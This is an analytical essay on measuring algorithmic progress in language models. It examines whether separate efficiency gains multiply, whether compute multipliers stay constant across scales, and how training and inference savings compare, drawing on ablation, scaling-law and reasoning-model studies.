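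In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues present a growth model that divides software into two stocks, training efficiency and inference efficiency. Each has its own equation for how research improves it, and progress in either can speed up research on both. The model can therefore represent a case that a model with a single A could not show, in which the feedback through training is too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself but is strong enough when combined with the feedback through inference.

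The drawback of using two stocks instead of one is that the model's condition for a self-sustaining acceleration then contains eight elasticities rather than three. Each elasticity gives the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Only one of the eight has a known value, which is 1 by definition.

The number of measurements grows even faster when techniques are measured individually. If all three conditions hold, ten techniques need ten multipliers. If each multiplier changes with scale, each technique needs at least two numbers, a level and a slope, which makes 20. Allowing every pair to interact adds another 45, even if the interactions are the same at every scale.

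There are almost no data on this. Ho, Denain and colleagues recognised that compute requirements might be falling faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but they had too little data to test this in detail, so they assumed a single rate. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers may have produced the largest recent jump in AI performance, but Forethought reports that no study gives a clean function from compute to multiplier for it. Such training seems to need a model that already succeeds some of the time, so experiments on very small models may reveal little about it.

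Expressing efficiency gains as a function of compute isn't necessarily more reliable than using a single number. Gundlach and colleagues put the total efficiency gain over an LSTM at 3,360× for 2023 training budgets. When they varied the difference in slope between the LSTM and the transformer by 25% in each direction, keeping the curves fixed to the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. A forecaster who replaces a constant multiplier with a poorly measured slope may therefore just be replacing a bias with a large uncertainty.

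Whether the extra numbers are worth collecting therefore depends on how badly the conditions fail. Brown expected testing this to be very costly for capital, but software researchers can do it more easily, at least at small scale. They can train the same model with each technique on its own, then with all of them together, and compare the gains.

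## Do separate improvements multiply?

Gundlach and colleagues made a comparison of this kind by starting with a modern transformer and replacing parts of it with older versions. Their single-component multipliers came from ablations, tests that replaced one part at a time. They also replaced four components at once. If gains multiply, the multiplier for all four should equal the product of the four separate multipliers.

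### Taking a transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues used a test model with only 3.6 million parameters and trained it on about 20 word-pieces of web text per parameter, which took roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP. They compared the versions at a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version reached. That loss is equivalent to guessing the next word-piece from about 200 equally likely ones. They tried several learning rates (the size of the optimiser's steps) for each version, because an old component may need a different setting.

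Two of the four changes, to the activation function and the encoding of word order, gave the multipliers of 1.17 and 1.44 reported earlier. The largest gain came from normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. Normalising before each layer's main calculation instead of after it gave 1.87, and a simpler formula gave another 1.09. Changing the schedule for lowering the learning rate during training made a difference of less than 5%. Multiplying these gains gives 3.55, but the four changes together gave only 1.33.

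| Comparison at a loss of 5.3 | Product of separate gains | Combined gain, from fitted curves | Combined gain, from individual training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four changes to the transformer | 3.55× | 1.33× | 2.7× |
| All tested changes since the LSTM | 21.7× | 7.9× | 5.9× |

The second row adds little evidence of its own. The 21.7 is the same 3.55 multiplied by the gain from the LSTM to the early transformer, so that gain must be about 6.1. Dividing 7.9 by 1.33 gives 5.9 for the same step. So nearly all of the shortfall in the second row comes from the four changes in the first row.

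The last column, which the paper gives in a footnote, probably offers the fairer comparison. The headline figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to models of many sizes, but Gundlach and colleagues fitted no such curves for the four components separately. The product of the four separate gains, 3.55, is therefore probably better compared with 2.7, the combined gain in individual runs. On that comparison, the four changes together delivered 78% of what multiplication predicts, measured in orders of magnitude, instead of 22%. In the second row, individual runs put the step from the LSTM at 5.9/2.7, or about 2.2×, so multiplication predicts a total gain of about 7.8, not 21.7, compared with a measured 5.9.

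The figure of 1.33 is also fragile, because the fitted curves for the early and modern transformers almost coincide at this loss. The paper gives their slopes to three decimal places, and rounding alone would allow any factor from about 0.7 to 1.4.

Gundlach and colleagues used the lower figure to reduce the contribution of these changes in their reconstruction of progress up to 2023, which totaled 3,360×. With 2.7 in place of 1.33, the total would be about 6,800×. They also had to multiply gains that hadn't been tested together. To estimate the total gain for small models, they multiplied 7.9 by other people's figures for mixture-of-experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into word-pieces, and got 75.8×.

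### Removing parts is not the reverse of adding them

Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall by comparing the transformer to a car. A Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Swapping old parts into a modern car one at a time would then make each modern part look more valuable than it is. They cite Adam, the optimiser from which AdamW derives, as a real example. It helps transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimisers.

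If this explanation is right, the result would reverse in a test that added components instead of removing them. Suppose two components do nothing separately but double efficiency together. Removing either one from the complete system halves its efficiency, so each looks worth 2×, and their product of 4× is higher than the true gain of 2×. Adding either one to the old system has no effect, so each looks worth 1×, and their product of 1× is too low.

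This holds for any two components. Let a and b be their gains when each is added alone to the old system, and T the gain from adding both. Removing the first from the full system reduces performance by a factor of T/b, and removing the second reduces it by T/a. The product of these factors, T²/(ab), exceeds T exactly when T exceeds ab. Four components can behave in more complicated ways, but a developer who tests new ideas on a 2017 transformer could easily find that the combined gain exceeds the product of the separate gains.

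A multiplier therefore depends on the rest of the system, as well as on the scale and the reference algorithm. Estimates of individual factors vary even between careful studies. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 44% gain from the newer encoding of word order, and cite earlier estimates of 10% to 30% and of 70%. They expect the gain to depend on the length of the passages a model reads.

### Seven recipes and seven datasets

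These ablations all used the same training text. In their discussion of data, Gundlach and colleagues cite an experiment, published by two researchers in September 2026, that also varied the text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the two researchers chose one public model recipe (the architecture, optimiser and training settings) and one public dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained classifier to select useful pages.

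The researchers measured performance with OLMES, a set of ten mostly easy multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. Loss would have been a poor measure here, since a model tends to be better at predicting text that resembles its training data. They trained models with five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At one of these budgets, about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, they trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset.

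At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data gave a multiplier of 12.0 and the newer recipe 3.7. The researchers also fitted a simple equation to the 49 scores:

score = average + recipe effect + data effect

It explained 88% of the variance, and they concluded that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent.

If the multipliers were independent too, moving from the 2019 pair to the 2025 pair would give a gain of 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44×. But the researchers also measured that move directly and reported a joint gain of 1.57× a year, which compounds to about 15× over six years, a third of the product. One standard deviation either way puts the joint rate between 1.49 and 1.65, or 11× to 20× over six years. Even the low ends of the separate rates, 1.45 for data and 1.19 for recipes, multiply to 26× over the same period.

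An additive equation can explain most of the variance even when multiplying the separate gains badly overestimates the combined gain. Suppose the researchers measured both separate gains from the 2019 pair. The multipliers are then 1 with neither change, 3.7 with the recipe change alone, 12 with the data change alone and 15 with both. An equation that adds a recipe effect and a data effect in logarithms explains 94% of the variance among these four, because most of the variance comes from the large effect of data. Yet the combined multiplier of 15 is only a third of the product of the separate gains, which is about 44.

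### Why additive scores need not give multiplying factors

The 88% also refers to test points, while the multipliers refer to compute. A given number of points corresponds to a fixed compute multiplier only if the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute and the slope stays the same when the methods change.

To see what happens otherwise, suppose the score with the old recipe and old data rises 6 points as compute increases from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Suppose also that, at every compute budget, the new recipe adds 2 points, the new data add 4, and both together add 6. To find a multiplier, we calculate the least compute the new method needs to match the old recipe and data's score at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

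| Old pair's gain in the first and second tenfold increases | Recipe alone | Data alone | Product | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points, then 3 | 4.6× | 22× | 100× | 100× |
| 4 points, then 2 | 10× | 32× | 316× | 100× |
| 2 points, then 4 | 3.2× | 10× | 32× | 100× |

The score gains add up exactly in every row, but the product of the separate multipliers equals the combined multiplier only in the first. When the curve flattens, as in the second row, the separate gains fall on its flat upper part, where each point takes a lot of compute. The combined gain also covers the steeper part, where each point takes less, so the product is too high. When the curve steepens, the product is too low.

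Flattening could therefore explain why the experiment found 15× instead of 44×, but it is less clear that the curve did flatten. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) models accuracy on these tests as an S-shaped function of loss, which is nearly flat close to the level of guessing, steep in the middle and flat again near the top. Very small models are more likely to be near the bottom, where the curve gets steeper as loss falls. If the models in the grid were there, curvature would have made the product too low, so curvature can't be assumed to explain the gap.

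The choice of reference is another possible cause, because a recipe's gain may differ between the 2019 data and the 2025 data. If we measure the recipe's gain on the old data and then the gain from the new data with the new recipe, both at the same score, the two factors must multiply to the total, because the second comparison starts where the first ends. The product can be wrong only when both gains are measured from the same combination of recipe and data, or when each comes from a different test.

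Some of the gap may also come from real overlap between the gains from better recipes and better data. In one case, the researchers' version of GPT-3's recipe became unstable when they used it to train on the Pile, a mixture of 22 sources that includes computer code and patents. More stable recipes and cleaner datasets may solve some of the same problems.

### Dividing the credit

When gains don't multiply, the credit for each depends on the order in which we count them. Suppose improvement X alone gives 3×, Y alone gives 4×, and both together give 6×. If we count X first, it contributes 3× and Y contributes a further 2×. If we count Y first, it contributes 4× and X only a further 1.5×. The total is 6× either way, so the order doesn't matter to a forecaster who needs only the total, but it does matter to anyone who wants to know how much progress came from X.

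The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages each item's contribution over all possible orders. Since multipliers combine by multiplication, the natural average here is in logarithms:

- X: √(3 × 1.5) ≈ 2.12
- Y: √(4 × 2) ≈ 2.83

These multiply to 6. If the recipe and data gains in the grid both start from the 2019 pair, the same method reduces them from 3.7× and 12× to about 2.2× and 7×, which multiply to 15.

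The method treats both improvements equally, but it doesn't predict what a developer would gain from adding X, which is not 2.12× in either order. The split also depends on the scale. On an ordinary scale rather than a logarithmic one, X raises efficiency from 1 to 3 or from 4 to 6, an increase of 2 in both cases, and Y always adds 3. The order no longer matters, and the two gains look independent. Because an interaction on one scale can vanish on another, additive gains in test scores are weak evidence about how gains in effective compute combine.

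Researchers have used Shapley values to describe AI progress for some time. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* used them because its equation is non-linear, so the coefficients alone can't show how much each factor contributed. It attributed 71% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, a later image classifier, to algorithms, but only 25% of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, a still later one.

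Ho and colleagues did the same for language models, dividing the credit for reductions in perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. They credited software with about 19% of the reduction between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3, and larger models and datasets with the rest. In their separate calculation in orders of magnitude, for 2014 to 2023, they had credited software with a little over 40%. The two calculations cover different periods and also divide different quantities. Readers who see one of these percentages without its unit could draw quite different conclusions about the importance of research, depending on which one they see.

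A full Shapley calculation also requires a result for every combination of old and modern components. Four components have 16 combinations, and ten would have 1,024. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison used six of the 16: the complete modern set, the complete old set and the four single replacements.

### What small models and a few seeds can show

Two training runs with the same recipe and data can give different scores because the initial parameters and the order of the examples are random. Researchers measure this variation by repeating runs with different random seeds. Magnusson and colleagues found that, for some datasets, accuracy on most tests had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points across repeated runs. Their models had a billion parameters and used far more compute than the largest in the grid. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that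 scores on one science test varied by 1.7 points over the last 30 saved versions of a single model.

Averaging ten tests reduces the noise, but measuring an interaction increases it, because the calculation subtracts one difference between scores from another and so combines the errors of four scores. If those errors are independent, the interaction's standard deviation is twice that of a single score. Suppose an averaged score has a standard deviation of 1 point and a tenfold increase in compute raises the score by 3 points. An interaction measured from single runs then has a standard deviation of 2 points, equivalent to a factor of about 4.6 in compute. With three runs for each combination, the factor is still about 2.4.

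The grid experiment found a gain of 15× rather than 44×, a shortfall of about a factor of three. The full grid had only one run per combination, although the scaling curves had at least three per point. On the published error bars, the gap is a little over two standard deviations if the errors are independent, which they probably aren't entirely. The researchers also expect the true uncertainty in the recipe gains to be larger, because they tuned little besides the learning rate. Noise could therefore explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

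The ablations and the grid both suggest that multiplying separate gains overstates the total, which is a reasonable working assumption for small models. Neither gives a reliable correction factor, because the ablation result shrinks greatly when the combined gain comes from individual runs, and the grid covers only one pair of broad categories. Applying a standard discount to every product of multipliers would therefore be a mistake, particularly for gains that developers measured by adding techniques instead of removing them.

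Better tests wouldn't need much more compute. The compute for the grid's 49 single runs would cover about 12 runs at each of the four corners, which would measure the interaction between old and new far more precisely. It would often also help to score the probability a model gives to the right answer, rather than its accuracy. Magnusson and colleagues found that such measures were at least as good as accuracy at predicting which dataset would do better at larger scale. But even with good measurements, the dataset that did better at 150 million parameters also did better at a billion in only about 80% of pairs.

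## Does a multiplier hold at every scale of compute?

Researchers measure most multipliers on small models, but forecasters apply them to training runs that use thousands or millions of times more compute. This is valid only if the multipliers are scale-invariant, meaning they are the same at every amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training three kinds of model at many sizes and comparing their scaling curves.

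### Two curves with different slopes

The three kinds were a modern transformer, a "retro" transformer with four older components, and an LSTM typical of the years before 2017. They had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters and learned from the same collection of web text. The researchers searched for the best learning rates separately for each kind, then fitted this curve to the results:

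L − L₀ = a / C^α

L is the loss, C is training compute, and L₀ is the part of the loss that scaling can't remove, set at 1.9. The exponent α determines how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. If two methods have the same α, one needs a fixed multiple of the other's compute to reach any target loss. If their exponents differ, the multiple changes as the target loss falls.

| Model | Fitted exponent α |
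|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 0.067 |

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it. The exponents make this multiplier proportional to the loss above the floor raised to the power −(1/0.067 − 1/0.093), or about −4.2, so it grows by a factor of (3.4/2.5)^4.2, or about 3.6, between the two losses.

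Fisher's formula would give the geometric mean of 7.9 and 29, which is about 15. This is wrong by a factor of almost two at either target.

Both multipliers come from points on the fitted curves that seem to lie slightly outside the data. Gundlach and colleagues fitted the curves to runs of at least 10¹⁶ FLOP, but the transformer's curve reaches the easier target at about 10¹⁵. The LSTM's curve reaches the harder target near 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each word-piece.

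The difference in slope is better supported than either multiplier. The 95% interval on each exponent is no wider than ±0.001, and a two-layer LSTM did worse than the one-layer LSTM at every size. The models read passages of only 128 word-pieces. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that transformers scale better than LSTMs because they make better use of long contexts, so longer passages might have widened the gap.

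### Extending the curves to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the training compute of a notable model in 2023, and combined them with estimates for other improvements.

| Change | Multiplier at 2023 budgets | Share of the gain in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better split between parameters and text | 3.7× | 16% |
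| Scale-invariant changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The first two changes are scale-dependent and make up 88% of the total. With only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same improvements might multiply effective compute by just 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would have delivered in ten years. A developer with very little compute may therefore have gained more from better chips than from better algorithms.

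The extrapolation is very long. The largest transformer run used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the transformer's curve has to hold for almost five more orders of magnitude. The LSTM's curve has to hold for about eight, up to around 10²⁵ FLOP, because the multiplier is the extra compute an LSTM would need to match a 2023 transformer.

Small errors in slope therefore have large effects on the multiplier. The range of 485× to 35,860× given earlier, for a 25% change in the gap between the exponents, assumes that the curves keep their measured values at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Without that assumption the range is 17× to 2.16 million×, but the curves then no longer pass through the measured losses, so the narrower range is more informative.

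A 25% error is much larger than the statistical uncertainty in the fits. Gundlach and colleagues worry more about tuning. They found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, and better settings at larger sizes could reduce the gap. One study used the right settings to nearly close a similar gap between optimisers for transformers, where researchers had long thought stochastic gradient descent was much worse than Adam.

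The 88% also depends on the disputed 1.33× combined gain for the four transformer components. If that gain is instead 2.7×, as in individual training runs, the scale-dependent share falls to about 81%. The share remained above half in all the sensitivity tests that Gundlach and colleagues ran.

The total of 3,360× is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 from published models. This is closer than the small-scale ablations came, but an estimate with so wide a range would agree with almost anything. The comparison at 2017 budgets is more convincing because the curves don't have to stretch as far. There the transformer's advantage comes to 77×, and Ho and colleagues had put it at 60×. (An earlier version of the paper, which Forethought quotes, had 91×.)

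Cunningham and colleagues write that these results show "conclusively" that performance doesn't depend simply on A × C, because past progress has mostly favoured large scales. One pair of methods with clearly different slopes is enough to show that multipliers aren't always constant. But the claim that most progress has favoured large scales depends on the long extrapolation, so "conclusively" is too strong for it.

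### A correction that is worth nothing at 10¹⁹ FLOP

The second scale-dependent change in the table is the move from Kaplan's rule for splitting a compute budget C to the Chinchilla rule. Under Kaplan's 2020 rule, the number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the amount of text as C^0.27. The 2022 Chinchilla rule increases both at similar rates.

Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the Chinchilla law for loss is correct. They calculated the loss a developer would get by following Kaplan's rule, then the compute that would give the same loss under the Chinchilla rule. The ratio of the two amounts is the multiplier. Their formula gives these values:

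| Compute used under Kaplan's rule | Multiplier for switching to Chinchilla |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 2.6× |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP | 1.5× |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.0× |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 1.8× |
| 10²² FLOP | 3.4× |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 18× |

The multiplier falls and then rises because Kaplan's rule makes small models too small and large models too large. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, it gives about 1.7 million parameters, though 10 million would be best. The two rules nearly agree at 10¹⁹ FLOP. At 10²⁴ FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives about 1.2 trillion parameters and the Chinchilla rule about 41 billion, so a developer who followed Kaplan's rule would train the model on far too little text.

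A level and a slope can't describe a multiplier like this. A laboratory that measured it at 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ FLOP would expect it to keep shrinking, and one that tested at 10¹⁹ FLOP would find no gain. Later researchers attributed Kaplan's mistake partly to the small models in the original experiments, so the rule was itself a bad extrapolation from small scale.

The historical gain is less certain than the formula suggests, because it applies only to developers who followed Kaplan's rule and then switched. Gundlach and colleagues say that for many models, nobody knows which rule the developers used.

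### One series of models, two rates of progress

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. As a result, the series of mixture-of-experts transformers described earlier improves by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but by 0% when measured against a dense transformer.

The two rates are consistent, because at any given level of performance

gain over the LSTM = gain over the dense transformer × the dense transformer's gain over the LSTM

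The first factor on the right stays at 2× by assumption, so all of the 63% annual growth comes from the second, which compares two older designs and grows with the training budget. Over five years, that growth compounds to about 11×. A developer who already uses dense transformers would get only a one-time 2× gain from switching to mixture-of-experts.

Forethought cites two studies against the constant 2×. One estimates the gain from mixture-of-experts at 7× with 10²² FLOP, and the other at 20× with 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates don't fit together well. If the gain grows with compute, the series improves against the dense transformer, but its rate of improvement against the LSTM is also higher than 63%. The difference between the two rates remains, because it depends only on how the dense transformer compares with the LSTM.

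Both references are valid. Measuring against an LSTM is useful for a history of the field since 2012, but it is a poor guide to how much the next invention will improve on current methods. Gundlach and colleagues point out that progress measured from a fixed starting point can continue indefinitely even if no one improves on the methods already in use.

### Improvements that keep their value

Many other improvements seem to be worth about the same at every scale. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, transformers trained with AdamW and with stochastic gradient descent had nearly parallel curves, as did the modern and retro transformers. They concluded that none of the four component changes is noticeably scale-dependent by itself. This is likely but doesn't strictly follow, because they scaled the four changes together, so one gain could have grown while another shrank.

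Earlier studies also found that changes in architecture rarely affect the exponent. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) call this the conventional wisdom in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They cite the optimiser Muon, which other researchers found to be about 40% more efficient than AdamW across scales when they adjusted its settings properly for model size.

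*Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for a new architecture. The architecture's multiplier over a mixture-of-experts model was between 1.13 and 1.29 at four scales, with no trend, and the two fitted exponents agreed to three digits. The paper also proves that the multiplier is the same at every loss, but the proof assumes the exponents are equal. The multiplier grows with the length of the passages the model reads, so it is constant only if that length is fixed.

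Chen and colleagues present evidence against the conventional wisdom. They added new blocks of layers to a transformer partway through training, and they tuned the scaling recipe separately for each design so that a badly tuned baseline couldn't create a false difference in slope. The growing model had a multiplier over a standard transformer of 1.55 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.8 at 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and they project 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

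They also checked the curve by training a model with eight times the largest amount of compute used in the fit, and its loss matched the prediction. Gundlach and colleagues did no such check for the LSTM. The larger model, with 7.4 billion parameters, used about 20 times less compute than a version of GPT-3 and matched it on a set of language tests. The advantage over a standard transformer was only 1.8×, so most of the factor of 20 probably comes from other improvements since 2020.

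An optimiser's advantage can also vary with scale. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) describes new optimisers that save about 40% of compute relative to AdamW, with an advantage that grows with scale.

These studies disagree less than their wording suggests. Chen and colleagues' multiplier grows by about 12% with each tenfold increase in compute, which they describe as a change in the exponent. The exponents of Gundlach and colleagues' modern and retro transformers imply growth of roughly 11%, which they treat as negligible. At either rate, the multiplier grows about 1.7-fold over five orders of magnitude. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute, and about 90-fold over the same range. Assuming a constant multiplier therefore causes a small error for most of these techniques,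 but a very large one for the change from LSTMs to transformers.

### Evidence from two sizes and from released models

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) had already proposed sorting techniques into compute-independent ones, which bring similar gains at low and high compute, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or even do harm until compute is plentiful. To check this classification, they trained a GPT-2-style model at two sizes.

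| Technique | Classification | Multiplier at about 50 million parameters | Multiplier at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Newer encoding of word order | independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these and Flash Attention | independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

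The last two techniques simplify attention, the step in which a transformer weighs how relevant each word is to the others. Both harmed the smaller model but did almost no harm to the larger one, as Sanderson and colleagues expected. They discuss the other rows less, where the supposedly compute-independent gains shrank in the larger model and the combined gain fell by nearly half. By the paper's definition, the techniques in those rows look compute-dependent in the opposite direction.

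The experiment covers too narrow a range of compute to support either reading. Both models trained for 50,000 steps, so the larger one used only about twice as much compute. If the combined gain kept shrinking at the same rate, one more increase of that size would eliminate it. Yet developers still use these techniques, or similar ones, in far larger models.

Data on released models cover a much wider range of compute. In their main estimate, Ho, Denain and colleagues assumed that better software raises b, the constant in their equation for capability. In an appendix, they consider what would happen if it instead raised k, the gain in capability from extra compute. Each tenfold increase in compute would then add more capability, so new software would help large training runs more than small ones.

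One way to look for this is to measure how fast capability rises at a fixed training budget. Ho, Denain and colleagues did so for 19 narrow bands of compute between about 10²³ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Capability rose by between 0.1 and 1.6 points a year, with no clear trend with scale. It rose fastest in the lowest band and next fastest in the two highest, which had only three models each.

They also can't rule one out. A proper comparison needs frontier models that started out with very different amounts of compute, and Ho, Denain and colleagues had too few of them. Their estimates of k, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for the newer LLaMA 3.1, suggest, if anything, that gains shrink with scale, but this is very weak evidence because there were so few models in each family.

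### Techniques that change rank

The multiplier between two techniques can grow with compute while the same technique stays better. It is a more serious problem if which technique is better changes with compute, because fixed multipliers can't represent that at all.

The transformer may be more efficient than the LSTM only above a certain scale of compute. Sanderson and colleagues cite earlier work that found LSTMs more efficient at small scales. Gundlach and colleagues' curves for the two architectures also cross, but only near 10¹³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the lowest compute in the range they fitted.

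Sparse attention may be another example. In Sanderson and colleagues' smaller model, it had the worst final loss of any version, but in the larger one it beat both the baseline and layer normalisation. However, its reported multiplier in the larger model is just below 1. By the paper's definition, a version that ends with a lower loss than the baseline should have a multiplier of at least 1, so one of the two results is probably wrong.

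The grid of recipes and datasets in Patel and Han (2026), *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, has two more possible reversals, though neither is good evidence of one. The recipe from GPT-NeoX, an open model, did better than GPT-2's at budgets up to about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP but worse at 10¹⁹. Patel and Han suspect noise in the tests, and NeoX still had the lower loss on a separate set of text. The Pile, a dataset, did much worse than OpenWebText, but Patel and Han expect it to do better at larger scales because OpenWebText has only about 9 billion tokens. This is a prediction, and both multipliers involve extrapolation.

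The best evidence concerns data filters. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) studied models that learn from images and their captions, with the data ranked by an automatic score for how well each caption fits its image. In the shortest training runs, keeping only the top 10% to 20% of the data worked best and keeping the top 40% worked worst, but with 20 times as much training, the order reversed.

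Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto found a similar reversal for language models in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026). They took about 670 million word-pieces from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. Then they trained models of different sizes, many of them on the same text repeatedly. The unfiltered text gave the worst results of the six datasets when they used little compute, but the best when they used the most.

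The reversal required both a model of at least 330 million parameters and a long training run. A model with 15 million parameters seemed unlikely ever to do better on the unfiltered text than on most of the filtered versions. Mohri and colleagues also added documents with randomly shuffled words. The shuffled documents made the smallest model worse, but most mixtures containing them eventually improved the 330-million-parameter model.

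Both studies used a fixed supply of data. A model learns less each time it rereads a text, so a strict filter loses its advantage once the model has reread the good material many times. The ranking therefore depends on the amount of compute relative to the available data. A laboratory that can collect more good text as its budget grows may never see the reversal. Mohri and colleagues estimate that their full archive of 240 trillion word pieces could begin to beat a widely used filtered version at about 10³⁰ FLOP, thousands of times more compute than current training runs use.

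## Is there a common unit for training, post-training and inference gains?

A developer uses compute once to train a model and again each time the model answers a question. The compute multiplier measures only savings in training compute, such as those from better data. It doesn't measure savings from running the finished model more efficiently. Letting a model reason for longer improves its answers but uses more compute for each one. Ranking these innovations requires an exchange rate between training compute and compute per use, and that rate depends on how much people use the model.

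### Three ways to reach the same score

Suppose a developer wants a model that reaches a certain test score. With the old methods, training takes 10²⁵ FLOP and each answer takes 10¹⁵ FLOP. Better data would cut training compute fivefold. Letting the model reason for longer would cut training compute tenfold, because a weaker model could then reach the same score, but each answer would take ten times as much compute. More efficient serving would cut the compute per answer fivefold and leave training compute unchanged.

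| | Compute multiplier | Total FLOP for 10 million answers | Total FLOP for 100 billion answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old methods | 1 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Better data | 5 | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Longer reasoning | 10 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁷ |
| Cheaper serving | 1 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |

Longer reasoning is the best of the three innovations for the rarely used model, and cheaper serving is almost worthless. The order is reversed for the constantly used model, where cheaper serving is best and longer reasoning is worst, taking nine times as much compute as the old methods. Longer reasoning beats better data only up to about 110 million answers. The multipliers in the first column are the same in both cases, so the developer can't use them to choose between the innovations.

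Davidson and colleagues noted in 2023 that someone who only wants to show that a model can do something should care mainly about the one-time cost, while a company with many customers should care about the running cost.

Even the cost of running a model combines unlike things, since companies can charge different prices for the tokens (word-pieces) it reads and those it writes. *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026) proves that the more expensive of two tasks can become the cheaper one when the ratio of these prices crosses a threshold.

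### What longer reasoning buys

Most of the post-training methods that Davidson and colleagues studied had multipliers above 5. In its newsletter, Epoch AI summarises the usual range for a single method as 5× to 30×. Many figures are lower bounds, because the published results showed only that a small model with the method beat a larger one without it.

One of their examples gives an exchange rate between training and inference compute. AlphaCode, a system for solving programming problems, generates many candidate programs and submits a few. A version with 300 million parameters and a million candidates per problem beat a version with 9 billion parameters and a thousand candidates, even though the larger model had taken about 100 times as much training compute. If the compute per candidate is proportional to the number of parameters, the smaller model made up for this difference by using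 about 33 times as much inference compute.

Reasoning models made this kind of trade common. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Berg (2025) estimated its value for o1, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 as the first such model. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the training compute and test scores of OpenAI's GPT models, and used it to calculate o1's multiplier over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. The multiplier was about 9× on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Across GPQA Diamond and two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH and Mock AIME, the estimates for early reasoning models ranged from about 1× to 100×, with a central figure of roughly 10×.

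The extra training probably took less than 20% of the original training compute, so most of the extra compute is used when people run the model. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg could roughly split the gain by comparing both versions with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They attributed about half of it to training the model to reason and half to the longer thinking. If the total gain is 10× and the halves are equal in orders of magnitude, each is worth about 3.2×. But extended thinking made the model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens, which is a lot of extra compute for a threefold gain if people use the model heavily.

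The split is uncertain because it assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet differs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet only in its reasoning training, and because the newer model wrote two to three times as much even without extended thinking. The total also depends on how long the model may think, so "reasoning is worth 10×" is incomplete without a token budget.

### The multiplier depends on the test

Researchers who study network designs can avoid some of these problems by measuring loss on a fixed collection of text. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes multipliers measured this way on OpenWebText. The method works only when every version learns from the same text, so Patel and Han used multiple-choice tests to compare datasets. Loss is also a poor measure of post-training, because a model that has learned to follow instructions may be no better at predicting web pages.

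Benchmarks allow these comparisons, but each one favours different improvements. Google's Minerva was a language model fine-tuned on scientific papers and other technical text. Using a simple scaling curve, Davidson and colleagues estimated the multiplier for this fine-tuning at 1,700 on MATH but only 5 on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems. When Minerva also generated many solutions and submitted the most common answer, the estimates rose to 1.2 million on MATH and 6 on GSM8K. They considered some of these figures implausibly high. A huge multiplier may just mean that extra training compute hardly helps on that test.

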